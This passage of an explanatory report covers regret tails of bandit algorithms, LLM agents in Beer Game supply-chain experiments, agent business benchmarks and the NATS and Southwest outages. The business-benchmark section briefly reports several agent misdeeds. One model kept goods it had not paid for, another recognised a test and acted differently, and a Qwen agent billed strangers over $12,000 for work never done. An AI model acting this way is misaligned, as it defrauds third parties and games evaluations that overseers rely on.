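The proof compares the real problem with an imaginary one, a technique called change of measure. With two options it goes as follows:

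1. Imagine a world in which Option 2 is unchanged but Option 1 has a mean of *m*, which is below μ₂. Option 2 is now the right choice.
2. An optimised algorithm does well in that world too. It chooses Option 2 in nearly every round and tries Option 1 only about log T / d(*m*, μ₂) times.
3. Rewards typical of the imaginary Option 1 can also come from the real one, through bad luck. Each such reward is less likely in the real world, on average by a factor of e^(−d(*m*, μ₁)).
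4. Over all the trials of Option 1, these factors multiply to about T^(−d(*m*, μ₁)/d(*m*, μ₂)). This is roughly the chance that the real Option 1 produces a record like the imaginary one. The algorithm sees only the rewards, so it then chooses Option 2 in nearly every round of the real problem as well.
5. The argument works for every *m* below μ₂, so the strongest result comes from the *m* that makes the ratio in the exponent smallest.

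For bell-curve rewards, the ratio is ((μ₁ − *m*)/(μ₂ − *m*))². If the real means are 0.1 and 0, the ratio is 4 when *m* is −0.1, 1.21 when *m* is −1, and 1.02 when *m* is −10. The ratio approaches 1 as *m* decreases, so the chance of a disaster is at least about 1/T.

The failure occurs when the better option happens to give low rewards in its first few trials. The algorithm then rarely tries it again, so it gets too few new trials to correct the error. This requires only a number of low rewards proportional to log T, and the chance of that many low rewards shrinks only as a power of T.

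The opposite error, overrating Option 2, does not last. If Option 2 has some early good luck, the algorithm keeps choosing it and soon learns its true mean. The error would persist only if the number of unusually high rewards from Option 2 were proportional to T, and the chance of that falls exponentially as T grows. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the algorithm's estimate of Option 2 is almost certainly accurate. Learned query optimisers can make both mistakes. If a model rates a slow plan as fast, running the plan exposes the error, but if it rates a fast plan as slow, the error may go unnoticed because the database is unlikely to run that plan.

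An example with a single bad reward shows why the tail is so heavy. Suppose Option 1 has a mean reward of 0.1 and Option 2 has a mean of 0, both with variance 1, and KL-UCB tries each once. To simplify the calculation, suppose also that Option 2's average stays at 0. If Option 1's first reward is low, KL-UCB returns to Option 1 once that option's growing margin has made up for the low reward.

| First reward from Option 1 | Chance of a reward this low or lower | Round of its second trial |
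|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 190 |
| −4 | 1 in 48,000 | about 3,900 |
| −5 | 1 in 5.9 million | about 280,000 |

Between first rewards of −4 and −5, the chance falls by a factor of about 120, but the wait for Option 1's second trial becomes about 70 times as long. Lower first rewards get exponentially rarer, but the damage they do grows almost as fast. With a first reward of −5, Option 2 gets about 280,000 trials, roughly 100 times the usual number for a million rounds. Option 1's second trial normally ends the error, because a typical reward lifts its score well above Option 2's. The total chance of a long error is higher than in the table, because a low average after two or three trials can have the same effect.

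Fan and Glynn simulated KL-UCB with these means and variances, and the chance of large regret fell at close to the predicted rate in runs of only 7,000 rounds.

### Wrong assumptions about the rewards

KL-UCB's margin depends on how noisy it assumes the rewards are. If it assumes a variance of σ² and the true variance is σ₀², Fan and Glynn prove that the tail falls as x^(−σ²/σ₀²). When the true variance is even slightly larger than assumed, σ²/σ₀² is below 1 and expected regret no longer grows logarithmically. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the tail falls as 1/√x and expected regret over T rounds grows about as fast as √T. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. The same holds for Thompson sampling.

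The assumption that rewards are independent matters just as much. If each reward resembles the one before, a spell of bad luck tends to last longer. In a standard model of bell-curve rewards with correlation β between consecutive rewards, the tail falls no faster than x^(−(1−β)/(1+β)), even if the algorithm assumes the right variance. With a correlation of 0.5, the tail falls no faster than x^(−1/3), and expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3).

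Milder dependence can also push the tail exponent below 1. Suppose the better option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 70%. With independent rewards, the exponent is 1.34. If the better option instead succeeds 85% of the time after a success and 60% after a failure, its overall success rate is still 80%, but the exponent drops to 0.76.

### The price of more exploration

Fan and Glynn make the tail lighter by exploring more. Their modified KL-UCB divides d by 1 + *b* when it calculates the margins, which widens each margin by a factor of √(1 + *b*) when rewards follow a bell curve. The tail then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+*b*)), and expected regret rises by a factor of 1 + *b*. If *b* is 1, expected regret doubles, but a regret ten times as large becomes 100 times as rare instead of ten times.

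No other algorithm can get this tail with a lower expected regret. If an algorithm's chance of a regret proportional to T falls as T^(−(1+*b*)) or faster on every problem, its expected regret must be at least 1 + *b* times the Lai-Robbins minimum.

The extra exploration also protects against wrong assumptions. When *b* is 1, expected regret stays logarithmic even if the true variance is twice the assumed one. A large enough *b* gives similar protection against some kinds of dependence between rewards. Fan and Glynn have no proof that the extra exploration works for the correlated bell-curve rewards, but it lightened the tail as intended in their simulations.

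Doubling a small expected regret seems worthwhile if it makes disasters far rarer, but the tail remains heavy because the probability of regret above x still falls only as a power of x.

### Rewards that give a lighter tail

The tail falls as 1/x only if the ratio in the proof can get arbitrarily close to 1, a property that Fan and Glynn call discrimination equivalence. It holds for continuous rewards whose probability falls faster than an exponential at the low end, including bell-curve and uniform rewards. It does not hold if the lowest possible reward has a positive probability, as when rewards record only success or failure.

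Suppose Option 1 succeeds half the time and Option 2 succeeds 40% of the time. The worst start for Option 1 is a string of failures. The chance that its first ten tries all fail is one in 1,024, and KL-UCB then does not choose it again until about round 0.6^(−10), or 165. The chance that its first twenty tries all fail is about one in a million, and the wait then lasts until about round 27,000. The chance falls faster than the wait grows, so the probability of a wait longer than x rounds falls as x^(−1.36).

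This lighter tail is still a power law, and its exponent gets closer to 1 as the two options become more alike. With more than two options, the second-best determines the tail. When rewards follow a bell curve, the chance of choosing the third-best option more than x times falls at least roughly as fast as 1/x², because both better options must give unusually low rewards for this to happen.

Fan and Glynn's upper bounds on the regret tail mainly cover families of distributions in which only the mean is unknown. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend these bounds to much broader classes. One class contains all reward distributions within a known range, and another contains those with a known bound on a moment, which may be heavy-tailed. They prove that a generalised KL-UCB has a regret tail no heavier than about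 1/x in either class.

Panda and Agrawal also show that neither class is discrimination equivalent, so the true tail may be lighter. When rewards can take only a finite set of known values, they find the exact exponent, which matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound. They leave the corresponding questions about Thompson sampling open.

### Policies designed for a light tail

A much lighter tail is possible if the algorithm gives up logarithmic expected regret. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) prove that every consistent algorithm has a heavy tail, whether or not it is optimised. They call a tail light if the chance of regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as e^(−T^β) for some positive β. This definition is more lenient than the usual one, but the chance must still fall faster than any power of T.

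Their own policy replaces the usual margin, which is proportional to √(log T / *n*), with one proportional to √(T log T) / *n*. The new margin is wider by a factor of √(T/*n*), so in a run of 10,000 rounds it is ten times as wide after 100 trials of an option and twice as wide after 2,500. The policy therefore tries both options evenly for a number of rounds proportional to √T, and a few unlucky rewards cannot make it rule out the better one. Later the margin shrinks faster than usual, and the policy settles on one option.

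With two options, the policy's chance of a regret proportional to T falls roughly as e^(−√T). On the hardest problems, its expected regret grows at about the same rate as a standard algorithm's, √T up to logarithmic factors. Its expected regret is higher than a standard algorithm's on easier problems, where one option is clearly better and the standard algorithm's expected regret grows only as log T. Unlike algorithms optimised for expected regret, the policy keeps its light tail and its √T rate even if it assumes too small a variance.

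Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested the policy on two options with means of 0.8 and 0.2 and a variance of 1. They ran each setting 5,000 times, with 500 rounds per run, so always choosing the better option would earn about 400. With the narrowest margins tested, the standard UCB algorithm averaged 350, but in a substantial share of runs it earned only about 100 because it nearly always chose the worse option. The new UCB version averaged 393 and had almost no such runs.

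The standard algorithm did much better with wider margins, averaging 390 at the best setting tested, so part of its poor result came from too little exploration. The new version can explore too much. In a test with four options, its average fell from 371 to 310 as the margins went from the narrowest setting to the widest.

There are also options between these extremes. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023), by the same three researchers, derives the lightest possible tail for each growth rate of expected regret. If expected regret on any fixed problem grows as T^β, the lowest achievable chance of a regret above x is roughly e^(−T^β) when the algorithm knows T in advance, and roughly e^(−x^β) when it doesn't. If β were one quarter and all the constants were 1, the chance of a regret above 10,000 in a million rounds would be about two in 100 trillion with T known and one in 20,000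 with T unknown. Knowing when the run will end can therefore make large regret much less likely, but a database tuner usually has no fixed end date.

### How far this applies to deployed tuners

The disaster in the theorem is a slightly worse choice repeated for a very long time, whereas Marcus and colleagues' tail catastrophe is a single very slow query. A tuner with low regret in every run could still choose plans as System B does.

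Deployed tuners also use context, such as the structure of each query. Simchi-Levi and colleagues extend their light-tailed policy to problems where the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features and the available options can change every round. Bao's neural network does not fit this model, and none of these theorems covers the tail of its regret. A network that generalises could use runs of similar plans to correct an unlucky record, but it could also wrongly mark down every plan that resembles the unlucky one.

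Retraining probably shortens these errors. Bao keeps only its latest 2,000 runs, so an unlucky result cannot skew its choices for most of a million queries. It also periodically tests critical queries, which keeps a good hint set from going untested indefinitely. But Bao discards good evidence too and has to keep exploring, so its expected regret probably grows in proportion to time, even on a steady workload.

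Changing workloads are harder to analyse, because Fan and Glynn's theorem assumes each option's rewards keep the same distribution. Simchi-Levi and colleagues allow for a baseline that shifts every option's reward by the same amount, as when a busy hour slows all settings equally. If a change makes a different option the best, their results do not apply, and a tuner that rarely tries that option may be slow to detect the change.

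Busy periods also make consecutive rewards similar, which suggests a heavier tail than the basic theorem gives. Fan and Glynn's model does not exactly match a live system, because they assume that an option's rewards change only when the algorithm chooses it, while the load on a live system changes all the time.

Some operators need only a good enough setting, not the best one. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, give the example of a cloud service that aims to answer at least 99% of requests within a time limit. They count regret only when the chosen option's mean falls short of such a target. If at least one option meets the target, their algorithm SELECT-LITE keeps expected regret below a constant, however long it runs, and the regret has a light tail. If no option meets it, expected ordinary regret still grows more slowly than T.

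The target makes this possible by giving the algorithm something to compare its current choice with. SELECT-LITE builds on SELECT, which picks a promising option, tries it repeatedly, and resumes the search if a cautious estimate of that option's mean drops below the target. An ordinary bandit algorithm stuck on the second-best option estimates that option accurately but has no sign that a better one exists.

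Like p99, however, such a target puts no limit on how slow the other 1% of requests can be.

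## How reliable are AI agents that run a supply chain?

AI agents can run a simulated supply chain at a lower average cost than teams of students. But their results vary a lot between runs with identical customer demand, and the worst of 30 runs can cost twice the average. One firm's mistake also becomes the next firm's input, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a single bandit algorithm.

### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

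Most of the evidence comes from the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. The players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, arranged in a line. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the line, and the factory decides how many to make. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer (a backorder) costs $1 a week. The players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees how much beer consumers want. In the usual version, consumers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on.

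In the bullwhip effect, small changes in customer demand become large swings in orders further up the supply chain. Suppose each firm in a beer supply chain wants its stock, including beer already on order, to equal three weeks of its latest demand. When demand rises from 4 cases a week to 8, the retailer has to replace the 8 cases it sold and raise its stock from 12 to 24, so it orders 20. The wholesaler, facing demand of 20, has to replace those cases and raise its stock from 12 to 60, so it orders 68. By the same arithmetic, the distributor orders 260 and the factory makes 1,028. Soon afterwards the retailer's orders fall back to 8, and the firms above it stop ordering because they have far too much beer.

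Smoother forecasts make the swings smaller. People often make the swings larger because they forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, an error John Sterman documented in a 1989 experiment. In 1997 Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang traced the bullwhip effect to four further causes: forecasting methods, batch ordering, price changes, and rationing during shortages.

### Low average costs and a wide spread

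*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents driven by large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, in all four roles. Each week an agent read a short description of its stock, backorders and latest incoming order, and replied with the quantity to order. The researchers compared the agents with 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all. Two of the researchers, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, also designed the light-tailed bandit policies described in the previous section.

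Over 20 weeks, the student teams' costs averaged $3,207. Agents using GPT-5 mini averaged $2,142 without any special help, and agents using Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, averaged $728. The best set-up told the Qwen agents the current customer demand and capped their budgets. It averaged $652, which is 80% less than the students. (The detailed results call this model Qwen2.5 3B, so there is some doubt about which model produced the figure.)

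Long and colleagues then ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same demand and the same instructions every time.

| Model, without special help | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $1,772 | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $2,103 | $8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $406 | $2,847 |

The worst runs cost about twice the average. That is a serious problem for a company that has to plan its cash and storage, but it is much smaller than the hundredfold slowdowns that Marcus and colleagues called a tail catastrophe. However, 30 runs would have a 74% chance of missing a disaster that happens in one run out of 100.

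A narrow spread is not enough either. GPT-4o mini, an older model, was the most consistent of those tested over 20 weeks. Its standard deviation was 13% of its mean, but that mean was $7,093.

### The students had the heavier tail

The 80% saving depends heavily on a few student teams that did very badly. Of the 11 teams in the 20-week average, four spent more than $4,700 and five spent less than $1,100. The median was $1,735, and the best set-up saves 62% against that. GPT-5 mini's agents cost less than the average but more than the median.

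Long and colleagues also excluded a twelfth team, which spent $208,920, as an anomaly. Including it raises the students' average from $3,207 to about $20,350, and that team alone accounts for 86% of the total. This is an example of Wierman's catastrophe principle. Excluding the team is a cautious choice when comparing averages, because it makes the students look better, but it removes the most extreme result from a study of reliability.

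Another experiment found the same contrast. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran LLM teams through a 20-period Beer Game 32 times per set-up and compared the variance of their orders with data from human teams. For DeepSeek-V3, the median variance was 19 and the mean was 39. For human teams at one university, the median was 20 but the mean was 8,434. The typical AI team's orders varied about as much as the typical human team's, and the human mean was higher because of teams with extremely high variance.

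So far, then, the agents' unreliability is large relative to their own average cost and small relative to what people do in this game.

The agents' costs also depend on how their goal is worded. When Long and colleagues changed the stated goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of backorder and stock costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. They call the effect on newer models negligible, but in their results the Qwen agents' average cost rose from $728 to $1,236.

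### Agent bullwhip and decision bullwhip

The classic bullwhip effect is measured by comparing orders within one run of the game. Long and colleagues define a second effect, agent bullwhip, by comparing the same firm's order in the same week across many runs. Agent bullwhip occurs when the variance between runs grows from one firm to the next up the supply chain, or from one week to the next at the same firm.

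The variation between runs begins with the randomness in an LLM's answers. Given the same situation, a retailer's agent may order 8 cases in one run and 10 in another. The wholesaler then receives a slightly different order in each run, and its own agent adds more variation. The early difference persists because it changes the stock, the backorders and the beer in transit that the agents see in later weeks. Across the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 varied little, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely.

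In a real market, demand varies too. Long and colleagues separate the two sources with a standard identity:

variance of an order = variance due to demand + variance due to the agents' decisions.

The first part is how much the average order changes from one sequence of customer demand to another. The second is how much orders vary between runs with the same demand sequence. Decision bullwhip is the growth of this second part as orders move up the supply chain. To isolate it, the researchers fixed customer demand at 4 cases a week in every run. Orders still varied between runs, and the variation was larger further up the chain and in later weeks.

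A simplified model shows how fast this can happen. Each firm orders enough to reach a target of θ weeks of forecast demand, plus a random error with variance σ². The forecast moves a fraction λ of the way toward the latest order each week. For the *k*-th firm up the line, the variance due to decisions is then at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(*k*−1)), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

The factor of 2 appears because a target that is one case too high adds a case to this week's order and removes one from next week's. Each firm then multiplies the variation in the orders it receives by at least Γ. If θ is 3, λ is 0.2 and each firm's error has a standard deviation of one case, Γ is 2.6. The standard deviation of orders is then 1.4 cases for the retailer and at least 7.5 for the factory. If the forecasts hardly react to new orders, Γ is close to 1, but every firm still adds its own error.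 The model allows negative orders, which the game does not, so it is more useful for explaining why variation grows along the chain than for predicting by how much.

### Why taking a vote does not help

Long and colleagues tried to make the orders more consistent by asking the model for 10 or 100 answers per decision and using the most common one. The orders varied about as much as before, and extreme orders remained. Using the median answer gave similar results.

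The first of their two explanations is that some randomness survives the vote and the supply chain amplifies it. This can't fully explain the result. In the simplified model, the spread in orders is proportional to the spread in the agents' errors. A vote that cut the variance of those errors to a tenth would therefore reduce the standard deviation of the factory's orders from 7.5 cases to 2.4, but the experiment showed no such improvement.

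The second explanation is more convincing. Voting removes random departures from a model's usual answer, but here the usual answer is often wrong. The models overreact to backorders and fail to account for beer already on its way. If most of 100 answers contain that mistake, the winning answer will too. Ordering this way also turns small differences in stock into large differences in orders, so a little leftover randomness is enough to make two runs diverge.

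### Retraining and budget caps

Long and colleagues therefore tried to change the agents' behaviour in two ways. One was further training with GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. At each training step, the model plays a group of simulated games. For each firm and week, the program adds up the firm's costs from that week on and compares the total with the group's average. It then makes the decisions that led to below-average costs more likely and the others less likely. All four firms share one model during training, so it learns from every position in the supply chain, but each agent sees only its own firm's situation when it plays.

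The other remedy was a hard limit on each agent's spending, set at twice the total customer demand over the game.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks, 30 runs | Mean cost | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Budget cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Retraining | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

Retraining gave the lowest mean and the lowest maximum. The cap did nearly as well on the worst run and needed no access to the model's internals, so customers can use it with commercial models they cannot retrain. Adding the cap to the retrained model improved results only slightly.

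Both remedies lowered average costs and made extreme costs less likely, because the largest orders were mistakes. Fan and Glynn's extra exploration, by contrast, worsens average performance to make extreme losses less likely. Over 20 weeks, a cap also lowered mean costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama's costs still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37% of the mean, down from 46%.

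When each firm retrained a separate model on its own costs, the results were worse than without retraining. Long and colleagues conclude that retraining needs cost data from the whole chain. But the successful version also scored each agent on its own firm's costs, so the benefit probably came from pooling the four firms' experience in one model. Independent companies might find such pooling hard to arrange.

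Setting the cap at twice total demand requires knowing total demand in advance. The researchers knew it, but a company would have to guess. If the guess is too high, the cap gives little protection, and if it is too low, the company cannot respond to a real surge.

### A typhoon warning

Agents that do well in ordinary weeks may still handle a rare event badly. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) uses a version of the Beer Game with daily orders and a port between the overseas factory and an importer. A typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days from day 17. On day 11, all four firms receive a warning that states this probability, and an update on day 15 raises it to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Orders take four days to arrive, so after the warning, only those the importer places on days 11 and 12 can get through before a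 closure.

The closure would hold up about 12 units, so the expected shortage is 6. As a benchmark, Joo and colleagues used a simple formula that orders up to a fixed target. In 1,000 simulated demand sequences, the warning helped the formula most when only the importer raised its target, by half the expected shortage, but this saved only about 1% of total cost. When every firm raised its target by the full expected shortage, costs rose because the retailer and wholesaler drained the importer's stock just before the port closed.

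The researchers then ran four LLMs on ten of the demand sequences, with and without the warnings.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Added by a closure without early warning | Average change due to warnings | Sequences in which warnings raised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, half-size buffer | 593 | +55 | −8 | not reported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +47 | +17 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +37 | +26 | 7 of 10 |
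| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +15 | +62 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +14 | +169 | 10 of 10 |

For the two Claude models, the warnings did more damage than an unannounced closure. Three of the four models ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a formula that covers the expected shortage would, and their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too. False alarms caused 44% to 90% of the added cost, depending on the model. Even when the port did close, the warnings did not measurably help any of the LLM-run chains.

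Sonnet's agents gave too little weight to goods already on order, the same error Sterman found in people. They gave these goods at most 27% of the proper weight, compared with 34% for his human players and 47% to 90% for the other models. They kept ordering during the closure. When the update correctly pointed to a closure, the importer's backorders tripled.

The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting with one version of the instructions, and ten demand sequences are too few to measure rare, extreme outcomes. The experiment does show that a model's low costs under normal demand are a poor predictor of how it will respond to an alarm.

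### A factory fire, and the same game played twice

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in another four-firm chain, with and without a fire that destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production for three of the 12 periods. Each model played three sequences of customer demand under each condition. At the supplier, the variance of orders was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. A textbook formula produced ratios of 41 without the fire and 120 with it, so the models were not always worse. The models often ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order, although the game has no fixed cost per order to justify this.

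The game already capped orders at 60 units, or one truckload. Average demand was 12 units, so orders could still swing very widely. Customers hardly noticed the swings, since in every game the chain delivered at least 94% of what they wanted.

The most useful result came when Amar reran GPT-6 Luna's fire games with the same demand and instructions. The supplier's ratio went from 8 to 134 in one game, and the factory's went from 7 to 113 in another. Judging by one set of games, the fire made the factory's orders about six times as variable, but the other set showed no difference (though some failed requests affected that set's comparison games). Three games per condition are clearly too few to measure the fire's effect, and small early differences can turn the same agents' game from calm to chaotic.

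Amar also found that the software had recorded failed requests to the models as orders for zero units, including in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions in the first round. This error distorted the experiment's measurements, and in a working supply chain it would mean 22 missing orders.

### From the game to real logistics

When customers in the Beer Game buy exactly 4 cases every week and orders still differ between runs, the agents must be responsible. The game is much weaker evidence of how much the agents would cost or save a real company.

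One reason is the choice of what to compare the agents with. Long and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers did about as well as students in the Beer Game, so the students' inexperience may not matter much. But a company that already calculates its orders with a formula needs to know whether the agents beat the formula. In Joo and colleagues' normal-weather games, all four LLM chains cost 4% to 77% more than the formula. In five of six comparisons in Amar's games, the LLM chains ended with less money than chains run by simple rules.

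The game may also understate the harm from large shortages. A backlog of 1,000 cases costs 1,000 times as much as a backlog of one, but in a real company a shortage that size could stop a production line or lose a major customer, so the harm could grow much faster than the backlog. On the other hand, an employee at a real company might question an order for 100 times the usual amount, which nobody does in these simulations. The game also leaves out multiple products, alternative suppliers, limits on factory capacity and some transport failures.

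Finally, the models may have learned about the game in training. Descriptions of its sudden rise in demand are easy to find, and Long and colleagues name the game in their instructions. Joo and colleagues left the name out so that models would be less likely to recognize it. The retrained model learned from other demand patterns, which makes its success more impressive, but the researchers report its results only on the standard pattern.

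### Simulated and real businesses

Experiments with whole businesses suggest how agents behave in less familiar conditions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), LLM agents ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In some runs, the best models of the time made more money than a human did, but their results varied more, and their performance often got worse as a run went on.

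The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The main score is the average final balance over five runs. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, and in September Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported an average of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. The leaderboard gives a margin of variation for each average but not the worst run, so a reader can't tell whether a model with a high average occasionally goes bankrupt. The balance also doesn't show harm to others. GPT-6 Sol sometimes kept goods it had not paid for, which improves its score.

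A model can also recognise that it is being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese press report by 新智元, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on a vending-machine benchmark. The model remembered details from the benchmark's paper, suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its score may therefore be weak evidence of how it would run a real machine.

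AI agents have done worse when running real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help, and all 15 lost money.

| Model | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $503 |
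| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $311 |

Fable did better than Gemini on average, but one of its businesses, a seller of funeral programmes, had the worst single result and accounted for half of Fable's total loss. Five businesses per model are too few to rank the models by their risk of rare, large losses. Astra's losses were small partly because it attempted little, spending only $65 per business on advertising and selling nothing.

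The starting capital in these experiments caps an agent's spending, but that limits only some kinds of damage. The AI agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office lost money partly by selling metal cubes for much less than they had cost. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. One of them, using Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, until the researchers cancelled the invoices. Its $300 budget did not prevent this because invoices cost almost nothing to send.

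## How does one small fault stop an airline, an airspace or a cloud service?

In air travel and cloud computing, thousands of flights or hundreds of services may depend on a single component. A small fault that disables this component can stop the whole network, and the disruption lasts if work piles up faster than people can clear it.

Four large failures between 2022 and 2026 show how this happens. One began with a data file that a machine-learning model needed, but none began with a bad decision by such a model.

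### UK air traffic control, September 2026

NATS is the main provider of air traffic control in the United Kingdom. Its core flight data system, the National Airspace System (NAS), maintains flight plans and gives each aircraft a "squawk", a code that lets controllers match its radar track to its flight plan.

Airways Magazine's *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect* reports that the failure began at 10:00, when an operator manually made a routine, valid request for a squawk. While the NAS was processing the request, a higher-priority message arrived, so the system paused the request, as it often does. An old defect in the code then made the request resume incorrectly, corrupting data and affecting some later updates. This could happen only if the message arrived during the one millisecond in which the system was part-way through changing a value.

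Such a defect can go unnoticed for years. Suppose, hypothetically, that high-priority messages arrive at random about once a minute, and that ten requests a day are each vulnerable for one millisecond. The chance that a message arrives in a given millisecond is about one in 60,000, so the fault would appear about once every 16 years.

The first sign of trouble came at 10:02, when the NAS lost its link to London Area Control, the centre that handles most flights above 24,500 feet over England and Wales. The link recovered after 45 seconds, and engineers found no hardware fault. But by early afternoon, controllers there had lost some live flight data. In its preliminary report, NATS (2026) explains that the link is designed to drop after a serious data error, to keep the error from spreading.

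Controllers could still see aircraft on radar and speak to pilots, but they had to hand flights over to neighbouring centres manually, a job software normally does. This added to their workload, so NATS kept flying safe by reducing the number of aircraft allowed in each part of the airspace and limiting or stopping departures. Airports became congested on the ground because more aircraft were landing than taking off, and some flights had to divert.

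The restrictions lasted about six hours, according to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026). NATS handled 6,094 flights that day, against a forecast of about 8,000. It counts more than 2,000 flights as delayed, cancelled or diverted. ABC News' *UK air traffic controller blames a millisecond-software glitch for flight cancellations* (2026) describes all of these as cancellations, which overstates the number cancelled. ch-aviation counts more than 1,300 cancellations that day and another 177 afterwards.

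The best-known cost estimate, £33 million, comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses major cyber incidents. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* that the Centre modelled what 1,152 cancellations, along with delays and diversions, cost UK airlines, airports, ground handlers and tour operators. The top of its range is £42 million, but the cost could reach £76 million if overseas airlines and 1,800 cancellations are included. These figures cover costs to organisations, so they leave out the time lost by passengers, 450,000 of whom had cancellations or delays of more than two hours by the Centre's count.

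Airlines and other organisations bore almost all of the cost, and NATS bore very little. Airlines had to look after stranded passengers, though the aviation regulator, the CAA (2026), thought passengers were probably not entitled to compensation as well. NATS therefore has less financial reason to look for such defects than if it paid for the damage.

The UK transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, asked why nobody had found the defect earlier. The preliminary report does not explain why, or establish whether something else in the system made the defect more likely to take effect. NATS promised a full report within 60 days of the incident. The CAA is carrying out its own review and expects to publish initial findings by the end of January 2027 and a final report by 8 March.

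### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Southwest's failure began with Winter Storm Elliott, a large and visible event. The airline cancelled 16,900 flights over Christmas and into the New Year, stranding more than two million passengers.

Restarting an airline's schedule after a storm is harder than cancelling flights, because each cancellation can leave pilots and cabin crew in the wrong city. Southwest used an optimisation program to reassign crews, and on an ordinary bad day it could produce new assignments before the affected flights were due to leave. In early 2023 Southwest's executives explained publicly, including to a US Senate committee, that the program could solve current and future problems but could not repair assignments for flights whose departure times had passed. During the storm, cancellations were so late and so numerous that many departure times passed before the program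 could reassign the crews. Staff had to rebuild assignments by hand, and crew members waited for hours on the phone to report where they were.

A simple model shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the program needs an hour to produce a plan for a group of crews, and one more cancellation among their flights makes the plan useless. If such cancellations arrive at random, once every ten hours on average, about 90% of plans are still valid when they are ready. If they arrive five times an hour, fewer than 1% are, even though the program runs just as fast.

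Southwest recovered by flying only about a third of its schedule for several days, which gave staff time to reposition crews and aircraft. The disruption also spread to customer service. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) describes a call centre so full that some callers heard only a busy signal. Many passengers did not learn of a cancellation until they reached the airport.

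Southwest paid more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements. The US Department of Transportation also assessed a civil penalty of $140 million, 30 times its previous record for consumer protection violations. Southwest was to pay $35 million of this to the US Treasury in three instalments. It received credit for the rest: $72 million for setting up a $90 million voucher scheme for future passengers, and $33 million for reward points it had already given to affected passengers. The penalty was for poor customer service, late notifications and slow refunds, not for the failure of the scheduling software.

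In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) cancelled Southwest's last Treasury instalment of $11 million and gave the airline credit for investing $112.4 million in its network operations centre. Southwest therefore pays the Treasury $24 million instead of $35 million. The assessed penalty remains $140 million, and the voucher scheme continues.

The Department justified the credit by citing Southwest's rankings among the ten largest US airlines. In the first nine months of 2025, Southwest ranked third for both punctuality and the share of scheduled flights completed, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. But averages over many months are weak evidence of how the airline would cope with another storm like Elliott. The investment is more relevant because it included tools for repositioning aircraft and crews after a disruption.

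### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

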